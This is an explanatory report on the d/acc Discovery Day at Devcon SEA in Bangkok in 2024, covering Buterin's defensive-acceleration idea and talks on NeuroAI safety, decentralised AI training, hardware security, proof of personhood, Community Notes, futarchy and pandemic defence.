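# d/acc Discovery Day at Devcon SEA, Bangkok, 14 November 2024

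## What d/acc means and how the Bangkok day was organised

d/acc Discovery Day was a full-day programme of short talks and panels in Bangkok on 14 November 2024. It formed part of Devcon SEA, the seventh edition of the conference for developers of Ethereum, which is a blockchain: a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in step without a single owner. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, organised the day with several others around an idea of his own, d/acc. It holds that people should speed up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and do so without handing more power to central authorities. The speakers worked on vaccines, brain interfaces, digital identity, betting markets, secure phones and AI, and nearly all of them had fifteen minutes or less.

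### The idea behind the name

Buterin (2023) introduced the term d/acc in *My techno-optimism* on 27 November 2023. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto published the month before by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which called for faster technological growth through markets. Buterin shared much of the manifesto's mood but thought the direction of technology matters as well as its speed.

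Buterin explained the difference in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with a podcast, by describing three drawings from the start of the essay. All three rework a meme about a boy on a road. In the optimist's version, a bear chases the boy along a single road to a bright castle, so slowing down means death. In the pessimist's version, the single road leads to a dark castle, and the bright one is somewhere beside or behind the boy. Buterin's own version has both the bear and a fork in the road, so the boy has to keep moving but can still take the wrong turning.

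The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement whose members want technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shares much of their outlook. He thinks the US drug regulator delays or blocks too many treatments, and that bioethicists notice the twenty people who die in a failed experiment but overlook the far larger number who die waiting for a cure. He disagrees with e/acc about AI, which he considers more dangerous than earlier inventions, and about weapons. He argues that enthusiasm for military technology makes sense only if you believe the strongest military power will reliably be on the right side. On this view, people who welcome American weapons because they help Ukraine are also betting that every later American government will be on the right side.

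Buterin also distrusts the obvious alternative of putting dangerous technology in the hands of a small, careful body. His example was OpenAI's non-profit board, five people whose job was to check the company's pursuit of profit. The board had just tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had kept its reasons to itself until employees threatened to leave en masse. Buterin ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead or see it delayed by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, though such polls measure little beyond the opinions of the people who happened to see them.

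The d in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. The last term refers to differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, had long discussed this policy. Buterin credits their literature and points readers to a 2022 account by researchers at the University of Oxford. He adds the political condition that safety should not depend on trusting whoever is in charge.

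He argues that the two conditions are linked, because free and decentralised societies survive more readily where defence is easy. Switzerland devolves great power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and it has kept its independence partly through shrewd politics and partly because it is mountainous. The highland peoples of Zomia, in Southeast Asia, stayed out of reach of nearby states for similar reasons. Conquest was the norm on the open steppe, where attack was easy. These cases are suggestive but too few to establish a general law, and medieval castles are a counterexample, since they favoured the defender but propped up feudal lords. Buterin (2025) acknowledges this in *d/acc*, saying he means Swiss-style defence, not feudal defence. Defensive technology evidently does not produce freedom by itself, and the result also depends on who can afford it.

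A more practical argument came out of Buterin's work on Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that funds Ethereum projects by adding matching money to many small donations. When some social media influencers ended up among the highest earners in the fourth round, he noticed that donors could signal that a project was good for the public but not that it was bad. He proposed letting people pay a dollar in the next round to take money away from a project. Lots of people hated the idea. Buterin concluded that groups without a central authority are reasonably good at rewarding but very poor at punishing, which can easily turn into mob justice. Defensive technology reduces the need for punishment. If computers are harder to break into, governments have less reason to hunt hackers across borders, and if vaccines arrive quickly, there is less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

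### What happens without each part

By January 2025 Buterin had found a neater way to defend the combination, by removing one part at a time. He writes in *d/acc* that someone who wants decentralised acceleration but does not care about defence may prevent a dictatorship by one particular group. But the world still favours attackers, so there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power.

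Defence under central control has a different problem, which is that the central authority may itself be the source of the danger. Buterin cites two examples from Covid: the possibility that government-funded laboratory research caused the pandemic, which remains disputed, and the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Even if the laboratory theory is wrong, the WHO example is enough to support his narrower point that one mistake by a central authority can affect everybody.

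Without acceleration, d/acc would mean decentralised defence plus an effort to slow technology down. Buterin objects that delay means losing lives and wealth, and that unless a totalitarian state enforces the slowdown, whoever cheats most gets ahead. He concedes that restraint has sometimes worked, as with nuclear non-proliferation. That example is awkward for his argument, because non-proliferation has held for decades and covers exactly the kind of technology that people most want to stop. He replies only that such arrangements cannot last forever.

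The 2023 essay appealed to readers who agreed on little else. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, published two days later, Michael Nielsen (2023) of the Astera Institute, a research organisation, wrote that the essay combined ideas people often think are in tension, and that it did not amount solely to "stop", "slow down" or "go faster". Wiblin remarked that it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a prominent account warning of extinction from AI had ever shared with approval. The idea also gained some business support before the Bangkok day, when Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, opened a programme for founders of defensive technology companies, offering a twelve-week stipend in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

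### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts defensive technology by what is under attack. He divides defence in the world of atoms into physical defence at the large scale and biological defence, which deals with pathogens, at the small scale. Physical defence includes missile shields, but he rates resilient infrastructure above them because he thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast or radiation.

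Buterin divides defence in the world of bits by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where they can, such as theft from a cryptocurrency wallet, while info defence covers cases such as misleading election posts, where they often cannot. His favourite example of info defence is Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on X (formerly Twitter) when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction. He also includes prediction markets, whose prices serve as estimates of how likely an event is. He concedes that calling all of this "defence" involves some shoehorning, since several of the tools help well-meaning people agree rather than keep anybody out.

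Clean indoor air is the most convincing example of d/acc. Suppose each person with a new virus infects 1.5 others on average. If filters and ventilation in schools, offices and trains prevent four in ten of those infections, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. Filters work even before anyone has identified the virus, because they catch particles of a given size whatever they carry. They are almost no use to an attacker, and any landlord or head teacher can install them without a health ministry deciding who must stay at home. In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends this way. Filtered air has already cut transmission heavily, so it is enough for 60 per cent of people to wear a mask when a pocket air tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive.

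Few technologies are so clearly offensive or defensive. Buterin observes that nuclear weapons favour attack while nuclear power favours neither side, and that a technology may play different roles over different periods. He argues that the word "freedom" also has unclear boundaries, but people still find it useful. That seems fair for an engineer choosing what to build, but it helps less when someone has to allocate money or restrict a technology, because they must decide where the boundary lies.

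### A day inside Devcon

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, holds Devcon every two years. The 2024 edition ran from 12 to 15 November at the Queen Sirikit National Convention Center. By 1 October, nearly 3,000 people had applied to speak, twice as many as for the previous Devcon in Bogotá, and the organisers had sold or given out almost 8,000 tickets, according to the Foundation's blog post *Six weeks until Devcon SEA in Bangkok* (2024).

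Most of Devcon consists of talks on Ethereum itself, but it also has community-led sessions. These are half-day or full-day programmes, each in its own room, for which people from the community choose the speakers. Devcon's organisers wanted them to cover subjects that matter to society as well as to Ethereum, and included them in the ordinary ticket. On 14 November the d/acc programme was in Breakout 3, while a session on blockchain games ran in a classroom and a speed-hacking contest ran in another breakout room. Anyone with a Devcon badge could attend the d/acc programme and leave at any time for a keynote on the main stage.

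The conference website credits the day to the "D/ACC Community". A planning page, Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day*, names "Vitalik Buterin, Vincent Weisser, Tim, and Juan", without surnames for the last two. The same page lists Juan Benet of Protocol Labs, a company that develops internet technology, as a speaker, but does not identify him as the organiser. Weisser and Benet were close to the project from the start. Buterin thanks both for comments on the 2023 essay, along with the economist Eli Dourado, who also spoke in Bangkok.

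The Foundation announced the day to the public in an October post, which listed it first among the community-led sessions and named Buterin, Weisser "and others" as its leaders. The post expanded "d/acc" as "defensive accelerationism", while the website used "defensive acceleration" and the planning page used "decentralized accelerationism". The planning page also included a goal beyond discussion, to "inspire actionable outcomes and potential projects", and invited policymakers and researchers as well as technologists.

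### The programme

Devcon's published schedule has 36 sessions, including three panels, and 445 minutes of speaking time, or just under seven and a half hours. It lists the sessions without headings; the blocks in this table group them by subject.

| Time | Subject | Sessions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:30 | Opening talk; political economy of d/acc | 2 | 30 |
| 10:30–11:20 | Neurotechnology and longevity | 6 | 50 |
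| 11:20–12:20 | Digital identity and community money | 5, with one panel | 60 |
| 12:20–13:05 | Public information and prediction markets | 4, with one panel | 45 |
| 14:00–16:05 | Pandemics, clean air, vaccines and medicine | 9 | 125 |
| 16:20–17:30 | Secure hardware, cryptography and scam reporting | 4 | 55 |
| 17:30–18:00 | Social technology and decentralised AI | 3 | 30 |
| 18:00–18:20 | Resilience in Ukraine and in global catastrophes | 2 | 20 |
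| 18:20–18:50 | Closing panel | 1 panel | 30 |

The morning lasted 185 minutes, the biology and medicine block 125, and the last part of the day 135. Excluding panels, talks averaged under twelve minutes, and one, on AI agents in prediction markets, had only five. That was enough time to describe a project and say why it matters, but not to present evidence in detail or take many questions.

The programme fits the four kinds of defence only loosely. Biology had more than a quarter of the day. It was also the field that already had funding, from Balvi, a fund that began with a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins (a joke cryptocurrency) and pays only for open-source projects. Physical resilience, which Buterin had called underrated in his 2023 essay, had two ten-minute talks near the end. Neurotechnology and longevity had two and a half times as long, although neither is one of the four kinds.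 Their place comes from another part of the essay, where Buterin proposes brain-computer interfaces as a way for people to keep up with advanced AI instead of being displaced by it. Decentralised AI, meaning AI that many parties train or run on their own machines, had two short talks in the evening.

The planning page listed five confirmed speakers: Buterin, Benet, Jay Baxter of Community Notes, Emad Mostaque of Schelling AI, and "Shayne" of Polymarket, a prediction market company. The final schedule includes the first four, but it does not list Shayne as a speaker or as a member of the prediction market panel.

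Buterin opened the day at ten o'clock. Devcon's session listing, *The d/acc Vision*, gave him ten minutes, and the recording (Buterin, 2024) runs for 9 minutes and 54 seconds. The abstract describes the whole event as a one-day summit and lists its themes, but does not outline an argument for the talk. Dourado then had twenty minutes on the political economy of d/acc, the longest slot for any single speaker. Buterin returned three times, for a panel on proof of personhood (ways to show that an account belongs to one distinct human being), a ten-minute talk on biosafety after lunch, and the closing panel with Dourado and the economist Robin Hanson.

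## Talks on AI, computer security, identity and public information

### Learning safety from brains

Only one talk that day had AI safety in its title. Patrick Mineault of the Amaranth Foundation, which funds research on longevity and neuroscience, spoke for eight minutes on NeuroAI, which uses knowledge of the brain to design or understand AI systems. In the abstract for *NeuroAI for AI safety* (2024), he argued that this research could make AI more secure and help people create technologies that inherently favour defence.

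Thirteen days later, Mineault, Zanichelli and thirteen colleagues published the full case in a roadmap of the same name, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which they revised in April 2025. The roadmap starts from the fact that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without constantly coming to harm, grasp what a speaker means and cooperate. If researchers knew how the brain produces these traits, they might be able to build them into machines. Because people also wage war and favour their own group, the roadmap proposes copying only the good traits, which assumes that they can be separated from the bad ones.

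It assesses eight routes. Three copy the brain at different levels of detail: models of the senses, models of a whole animal acting in a virtual body, and simulations built up from maps of individual neurons. Another three use the brain to guide training, by fine-tuning AI on brain recordings, working out what acts as a reward in the brain, or retracing the challenges that shaped its evolution. Of the last two, one scales up psychologists' models of reasoning and the other examines AI systems with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

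The most concrete route starts with vision. Someone can make an image-recognition system misread a picture by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. To find out why people are harder to fool, researchers record thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of several mice while the animals look at photographs. They then train a neural network to predict each neuron's response. The network has a shared core, which turns a picture into a set of features, and a separate readout for each neuron, which weights those features. Researchers can use this "sensory digital twin" to run experiments that would be impossible in a live animal. They could also train an AI vision system to match the twin's internal activity.

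Mineault and colleagues pooled ten studies to estimate how much recording this takes. They measured accuracy as the share of a neuron's predictable variation that the twin gets right, and found that it follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = σ(a log t + c)

Here t is recording time, a and c are constants fitted to the data, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Reaching 80 per cent would take about 3 hours of recording in the first visual area of a macaque, 8 hours in the same area of a mouse, and 26 hours in a macaque area that handles a later stage of vision. A single session with current probes lasts three to four hours at most, but pooling data from several animals reduces the recording needed from each new one. A core trained on eight mice needed 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match what otherwise took 76 minutes. These figures are a best case, because the test pictures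 resembled the training pictures.

The weak point is the step from an accurate twin to a safer AI. No known study had trained a network simply to imitate brain recordings at scale and then tested it on altered images, so the roadmap reports a simulation instead. A small network already hardened against attack stood in for the brain, and a second network learned from it. In the test with the least data, ordinary training gave 45 per cent accuracy under attack, and matching the first network's internal activity raised this to 62 per cent. Adversarial training, the standard defence of training on altered examples, reached 68 per cent. Adding matching to adversarial training gained at most one point. Real brain recordings are noisy, and in a further test the benefit of matching shrank and then disappeared as noise increased.

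That result is discouraging for the route that has had the most engineering work. It also concerns perception, while the authors say they care most about future autonomous agents. The routes that deal with goals and rewards are more relevant to such agents but are less developed.

The other brain talks were about as short. Devcon's schedule lists talks by Juan Benet on neurotechnology as "humanity's next frontier", Milan Cvitkovic on its opportunities and challenges, Mackenzie Dion on interfaces that read from the brain before writing to it, and niamh on whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer). Mineault and colleagues cite a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most useful neuroscience contribution to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

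### AI trained on scattered machines

Two evening talks covered decentralised AI. The first was Mostaque's *Open + Decentralized AI* (2024), but the archived recording lasts 25 seconds, too short to show what he argued. Vincent Weisser followed with *A d/acc vision for decentralized ai*. Devcon's listing describes the day in general rather than his argument, but mentions that he started a company, Prime Intellect, to work on decentralised and open-source AI. The company was then testing the idea by training a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on machines in several parts of the world. Training began on 11 October, and Prime Intellect released the model as INTELLECT-1 on 29 November.

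The main obstacle to such training is communication. In a data centre, thousands of processors compare results after every small adjustment to the model, which requires very fast cables. Over the internet, each site instead trains its own copy for, say, a hundred steps. The sites then exchange only the total change each has made, average those changes and start the next round from the same updated model. They communicate a hundredth as often, but the copies drift apart between exchanges.

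For its next model, the company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and its trainers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. Most of the work is generating attempts, which each machine can do without communicating with the others. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Anyone could contribute a machine, and much of the work could run on consumer-grade processors. The contributed machines downloaded the latest version of the model, attempted mathematics and coding problems, and sent back the results. Trusted central computers then updated the model, and relay servers distributed the new version.

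Contributors earn rewards for this work, so they have a reason to cheat, for instance by running a smaller, cheaper model. Software on each machine therefore records a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), which slows the work by about 1 per cent. A checker reruns the finished text through the real model and compares fingerprints. This can be up to a hundred times faster than writing the text, because the checker can process it all at once. A formula chooses each contributor's questions based on their address, the training step and their number of previous submissions, so they cannot pick easy ones.

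The system was open to outsiders but relied on central relay servers. Prime Intellect's team chose these over direct exchange between contributors, partly because direct exchange would have exposed contributors' internet addresses to one another. The company has since moved further from its original idea. It trained INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, on a cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 processors. The model has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. According to OpenRouter's catalogue entry *INTELLECT-3*, it started from an existing model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base.

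In 2026 the company turned to selling a training platform and running models for customers. *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* (Palazzolo) calls it a "neocloud", a newer kind of company that rents out computing power for AI, and puts its value in July at $1 billion. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how the company's coding agent directed more than 2,000 other agents for two weeks to rewrite its own software. Little of this depends on volunteers' machines, and Prime Intellect has so far done more to make AI open than to decentralise its training.

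There is still a political case for spreading training across many machines. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that a few firms control the chips and data centres, and that networks of smaller groups could build capable models if ordinary machines could each train a piece. But this concentration also makes AI possible to regulate, because governments can find large data centres, measure them and cut off their supply of chips. Spreading out training would therefore weaken regulators' control over AI as well as the companies'.

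Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish one developer spreading a training run over several data centres from a community pooling its own machines, two cases that policy debates often confuse. Spreading out a run lets the developer keep each part below the size that triggers a report to the authorities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. When a community pools its machines, regulators may have nobody to order to stop. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits, including less concentrated power and access to data that its owners will not hand over. They think export controls on chips would still matter.

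The team behind INTELLECT-2 could have stopped its training, because they ran the central computers. The more immediate risk of misuse comes from publishing finished models, because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. That risk is the same whether a model was trained on an ordinary cluster, as INTELLECT-3 was, or on a thousand home computers. A supporter of d/acc could therefore favour distributed training and still want limits on which models people release, though it is hard to see who would enforce those limits without the kind of central authority that Buterin distrusts.

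### Why a chip is hard to trust

Quintus Kilbourn, a researcher at Flashbots, a company that works on how Ethereum transactions are ordered, opened the security block with *Hardware Security* (Kilbourn, 2024). Every software protection depends on the assumption that the chip underneath does what its maker says. Kilbourn warned in his abstract that such assumptions "are often shakier than we realise" and proposed to explore a firmer foundation.

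Devcon's *Quintus Kilbourn* mentions his work on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot see inside. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement of which program is running inside, so a remote user can check the program before sending private data. The signature does not show whether the manufacturer kept a copy of the key or whether someone added a hidden circuit.

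Software is easier to check than hardware because a user can compute a fingerprint of a file just before running it. At 36C3, a hackers' congress held in Germany in 2019, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang explained that this fails for chips because people check them in one place and use them in another. Someone may swap a chip during packaging or shipping, after it has passed the factory's tests. Huang also pointed to firmware, the hidden code inside almost every component, and to implants added after manufacture.

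Some checks are still possible. A manufacturer can publish the chip's design so that outsiders can look for flaws, and its firmware in a form they can rebuild and compare. Buyers can also take a random sample of chips apart under a microscope. If an attacker has altered one chip in a hundred, inspecting 50 gives about a 40 per cent chance of finding an altered one, and inspecting 300 gives about 95 per cent. But the inspection destroys the chips, and it is almost useless against an attacker who alters only the chip going to a particular victim. Markus Haas, who spoke next, presented a phone and operating system designed to give owners more control, though they still have to trust the phone's chips.

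Cryptographers hope to replace some of this trust with mathematics. Two familiar tools already do so in part. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, and multi-party computation lets several people calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Dai and Venkitasubramaniam (2024), in *Programmable Cryptography and d/acc*, planned to discuss three more ambitious ones:

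- Functional encryption gives someone a key that reveals one fact about encrypted data, such as whether an email is spam, but not the data itself.
- Witness encryption locks a message so that only someone who has the solution to a stated problem can open it.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that people can run it but cannot tell how it works inside, beyond what its behaviour gives away.

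With strong enough obfuscation, a program could keep a secret on an untrusted computer, as sealed chips do now. In their abstract, the speakers called these tools theoretically feasible and "moving towards real-world practicality", but in 2024 obfuscation was still far too slow for ordinary programs. Devcon's *Programmable Cryptography and d/acc* (2024) also lists Dai as a research partner at 1kx, where his work includes investing in this kind of technology, so he had a stake in its success.

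Most victims of online crime lose their money to a persuasive caller, which a secure phone chip does not prevent. Shen (2024), in *Empowering a Safer Internet*, presented Whoscall, an app with more than 17 million users that identifies unknown callers and text messages and scans for fraudulent websites, and its Thai feature, Scam Alert. *Thailand Faces Unprecedented Scam Crisis with ₿115.3 Billion Lost Annually*, from the anti-scam alliance GASA, gives the loss in baht. It reports that 74 per cent of financial scam victims told their payment service, but only 29 per cent recovered any money. It also reports that 66 per cent of the people who thought they could recognise a scam had fallen for one.

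These figures suggest that warnings before a payment are more useful than complaints afterwards. A shared list of reported numbers can provide such warnings, because one victim's report protects the next person called from the same number. The list cannot help the first person called from a new number, and scammers change numbers cheaply. Whoscall is run by a company, so it meets d/acc's condition on defence better than the one on decentralisation.

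### Proving that an account belongs to one person

Online votes and payments to every citizen fail if one person can open a thousand accounts. Bloemen, who was head of blockchain at Worldcoin, gave this as the reason for the project in an earlier talk, *Privacy preserving proof of personhood*. Worldcoin scans people's eyes. In Bangkok, Bloemen had eight minutes to discuss this method, and another speaker, Lasha, had eight minutes to discuss the main alternative, which uses the chip in a passport.

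Worldcoin's scanner photographs the iris and turns its pattern into a string of digits. The system compares the string with those of everyone already registered and accepts the person if none is close. The comparison must be extremely accurate, because if two different people matched once in a million comparisons, a newcomer to a list of a million people would have a 63 per cent chance of a false match. Once registered, people can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are on the list without revealing which entry is theirs.

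A passport chip holds the owner's details and a digital signature from the issuing government. The owner reads the chip with a phone, which produces a zero-knowledge proof that the signature is valid. To prevent repeat registrations, the phone also derives a code from the passport that stays the same each time but does not show the owner's name. *Digital Identity in Ethereum*, a guide to Devcon's identity talks, describes another project of this kind, ZKpassport.

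| | Iris scan | Passport proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | These eyes match nobody already registered | A government signed this passport, and nobody has registered it before |
| What a website learns | A registered person is using the account | Only the facts the owner chooses to prove, such as being over 18 |
| Where the privacy risk lies | The system has to keep eye codes for later comparisons | The government has the same data and may be able to work out who registered |
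| What it fails to stop | Sale or loan of accounts; a hacked scanner that invents people | Sale or loan of accounts; dual nationals who register twice; a state that issues passports to invented people |
| Whom it leaves out | People with no scanner nearby, or who refuse a scan | People without a chip passport |

Neither passport checks nor iris scans show that the person who registered is the one using the account today, which is a serious gap where people are poor enough to sell an account for a few dollars. Passport checks are cheaper to roll out because governments have already issued the documents, but a hostile government could flood a vote with fake citizens. Iris scans avoid that problem but make the system depend on whoever builds the scanners. In his longer Devcon talk two days earlier, *Exploring Proof of Personhood*, Bloemen (2024) proposed protecting privacy with zero-knowledge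 proofs and multi-party computation, so that no single party needs to hold a readable iris code.

Martin Köppelmann's Circles is based on personal trust. Each member issues a personal currency, which others accept only if they trust that member, so a thousand fake accounts are worth nothing until real people vouch for them. The twenty-minute *Proof of personhood panel* (Buterin, Bloemen and colleagues, 2024) covered all three approaches. Using several at once seems sensible, since an attacker who can forge passports may not be able to deceive a scanner or win real people's trust.

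### How Community Notes finds agreement

Identity checks can limit each person to one vote, but a majority can still be partisan. Community Notes addresses this by taking into account who agrees as well as how many. Devcon describes Jay Baxter, who spoke on this subject, as the project's founding machine-learning lead.

Users rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the published method predicts each rating as a sum:

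rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, is the average level of all ratings, and i_u measures how generous a particular user is. The last term captures viewpoint, with f_u as the user's position on a scale and f_n as the note's. The user tends to like the note if the two have the same sign and dislike it if the signs differ. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings. It infers users' positions from how they have rated other notes, so nobody has to label them as left or right.

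In a simple example, 90 out of 100 users rate each of two notes helpful and 10 rate it unhelpful. μ is 0.4, all users are equally generous (so i_u is 0), and the two political camps sit at +1 and −1. The first note's 90 supporters are all in the +1 camp and its 10 opponents are all in the −1 camp. The values that fit are i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5, which predict 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the +1 camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the −1 camp. In each camp, 90% of users rate the second note helpful. Viewpoint doesn't affect these ratings, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.5. The usual threshold for showing a note is an i_n of about 0.4, so X shows the second note but not the first.

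The real calculation also penalises large values, more heavily for i_n than for the viewpoint terms, so a note gets credit for general helpfulness only when viewpoint cannot explain its ratings. This makes it hard for one side to get a note shown just by outnumbering the other. However, an accurate note may never appear if one side dislikes the facts, and organised users could build up a false rating history to pass as members of the other side.

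### Betting on policies

Robin Hanson's talk was about using betting markets to make decisions as well as settle facts. A prediction market pays people for being right, so its prices tend to combine what informed traders know. Under futarchy, his proposal for government, citizens vote on what they want and the government uses betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve it. In the abstract of *Public epistemics and futarchy*, Hanson (2024) wrote that he had begun outlining such uses of betting markets 35 years earlier, and that the past year had brought substantial trials in cryptocurrency projects, especially for governance.

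Suppose a city's voters decide they want average household income to be higher in five years' time, and the council is considering a tram line. Traders can buy two contracts, each of which will pay $1 for every $1,000 of average income at that date. The first applies only if the city builds the tram and the second only if it does not. Traders get their money back on the contract that does not apply. If the first trades at $52.40 and the second at $48.60, traders expect an average income of $52,400 with the tram and $48,600 without it, so the city builds it.

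The standard objection is that these prices reflect what will probably accompany the tram, which may differ from what the tram will cause. For example, a boom and a slump might be equally likely. Average income without the tram would be $54,000 in a boom and $48,000 in a slump, and the tram would reduce either figure by $1,000. The council, which treats the market only as advice, would build nine times out of ten in a boom and one time out of ten in a slump, so a decision to build would usually mean a boom. Expected income would then be 0.9 × $53,000 + 0.1 × $47,000 = $52,400 if the council builds, and 0.1 × $54,000 + 0.9 × $48,000 = $48,600 if it doesn't. These forecasts are accurate and match the prices above, but the tram would make every household poorer.

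Requiring the council to follow the prices solves part of the problem, because the council can no longer act on what it knows about the economy. But traders who buy early still know that later news will move the prices and so affect the decision. A more reliable remedy is to make a small share of decisions by lottery and let only the bets on those decisions stand, because a lottery result carries no information about the economy. The drawback is that most bets are void and the city sometimes acts contrary to the market prices. Whether futarchy works depends on such details. Hanson had discussed the design of these markets in a half-hour session elsewhere at Devcon the day before. He also joined the *Prediction market panel* (2024), which included Köppelmann and Joey Krug, a co-founder of the early prediction market Augur.

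Markets also need enough traders, and few people will spend a day researching a question on which they can win ten dollars. In a five-minute talk, *AI Agents x Prediction Markets*, David (2024) presented AI programs that trade by themselves. According to his abstract, he planned to cover their advantages over human traders. His case has become stronger since September 2026, when AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). Cheap and skilled AI forecasters could make markets on small local questions worthwhile. But if most of them run on the same few models, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a price that seems to combine thousands of opinions may reflect only a few independent ones.

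## Talks on pandemics, health and physical disasters

The biology talks began after lunch and ran for just over two hours. Most of the nine correspond to stages in stopping an outbreak: noticing unusual illness, identifying the pathogen with a sensor, slowing its spread with clean air, and providing longer protection with a vaccine. Buterin opened with a ten-minute talk, *Visions of a Viable d/acc Biosafety Strategy*. Devcon's entry for the talk has only the general description of the day, but Buterin has set out the strategy in his essays.

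The d/acc approach to pandemics relies on several partial defences instead of a single perfect one. Cleaner air that prevents 40 per cent of infections would stop a virus that each person passes to 1.5 others, but if each person infects three, it only reduces that number to 1.8. Testing that prevents 30 per cent of the remaining infections reduces it to 1.26, and a vaccine that prevents 30 per cent of those still left reduces it to 0.88, so the outbreak shrinks. This calculation overestimates the effect if the people who ignore tests also refuse vaccines, because the virus can keep spreading among them. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, people combine defences in this way, and Bitcoinist notes that these include vaccine code that developers can update instantly.

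Buterin was also paying for some of this work through Balvi, a fund that grew out of his windfall of Shiba Inu coins. He had destroyed 90 per cent of the coins, then worth more than $6 billion, and given the rest to CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India, according to The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*. CryptoRelief later returned $100 million for him to spend on riskier projects worldwide, and he co-founded Balvi to direct the money. His announcement, reproduced in *Vitalik creates USD100m org to fund covid science and relief*, listed vaccine research, air filtration, ventilation and testing. At least two of the afternoon's speakers, Raina MacIntyre and Soham Sankaran, led projects that Balvi had supported.

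### Noticing an outbreak

MacIntyre heads the biosecurity programme at the Kirby Institute, a medical research centre in Sydney. She spoke about "unnatural" pandemics, which start with a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. In the abstract of *Dark winter*, MacIntyre (2024) argued that denial, silence and cover-up recur throughout the history of such outbreaks. In one well-known case, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

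EPIWATCH, the early warning system MacIntyre leads, uses AI to search news reports and other public material for signs of unusual illness, such as several reports of severe pneumonia in one town. Analysts can then investigate without waiting for a health ministry to confirm anything. Devcon's *Raina MacIntyre* mentions Balvi's support and calls the system "open-source". In this field the term usually refers to information that anyone can read, and does not necessarily mean that the code is public.

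Early warning matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, health workers who start two weeks sooner face about one twenty-fifth as many cases. They lose that advantage if the system produces so many false alarms that they stop checking them. The software works worst where governments control the press or sick people never reach a clinic, because nobody publishes reports for it to find.

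The history of cover-ups supports MacIntyre's case for independent warning. Her larger claim, that unnatural pandemics pose an existential threat, depends on what advances in genetic engineering will make possible, because no past laboratory accident came close to ending civilisation. She suggests that these advances could make bringing back extinct viruses routine.

Just before MacIntyre, Alina Chan gave a talk called *The challenges of leaving laboratory outbreaks to scientists*. Chan works at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, and co-wrote *Viral*, a book about the search for the origin of Covid-19. She has argued elsewhere that the pandemic probably began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. That June, however, an expert group advising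 the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the early genetic sequences and laboratory records the group had requested.

Chan's title raises a problem whichever explanation is right. The people best qualified to investigate a virus laboratory often collaborate with its staff or depend on the same funders, and they would face tighter rules if it were at fault. But investigators from outside the field may not be able to interpret a viral genome. An inquiry therefore needs both expert advice and members who have no stake in the result and can demand records. Buterin's preferred defences avoid part of this difficulty, since an air filter works equally well against a virus from a market or a laboratory.

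### Testing and cleaning the air

Tom Cirrito's company, Varro, is developing a semiconductor-based sensor for pathogens in breath and indoor air. In *Going from Alzheimer's to Pandemics*, Cirrito (2024) promised "significant improvements in speed, sensitivity, and cost" and said the company would offer the technology as open source. The abstract includes no measurements to support the claimed improvements.

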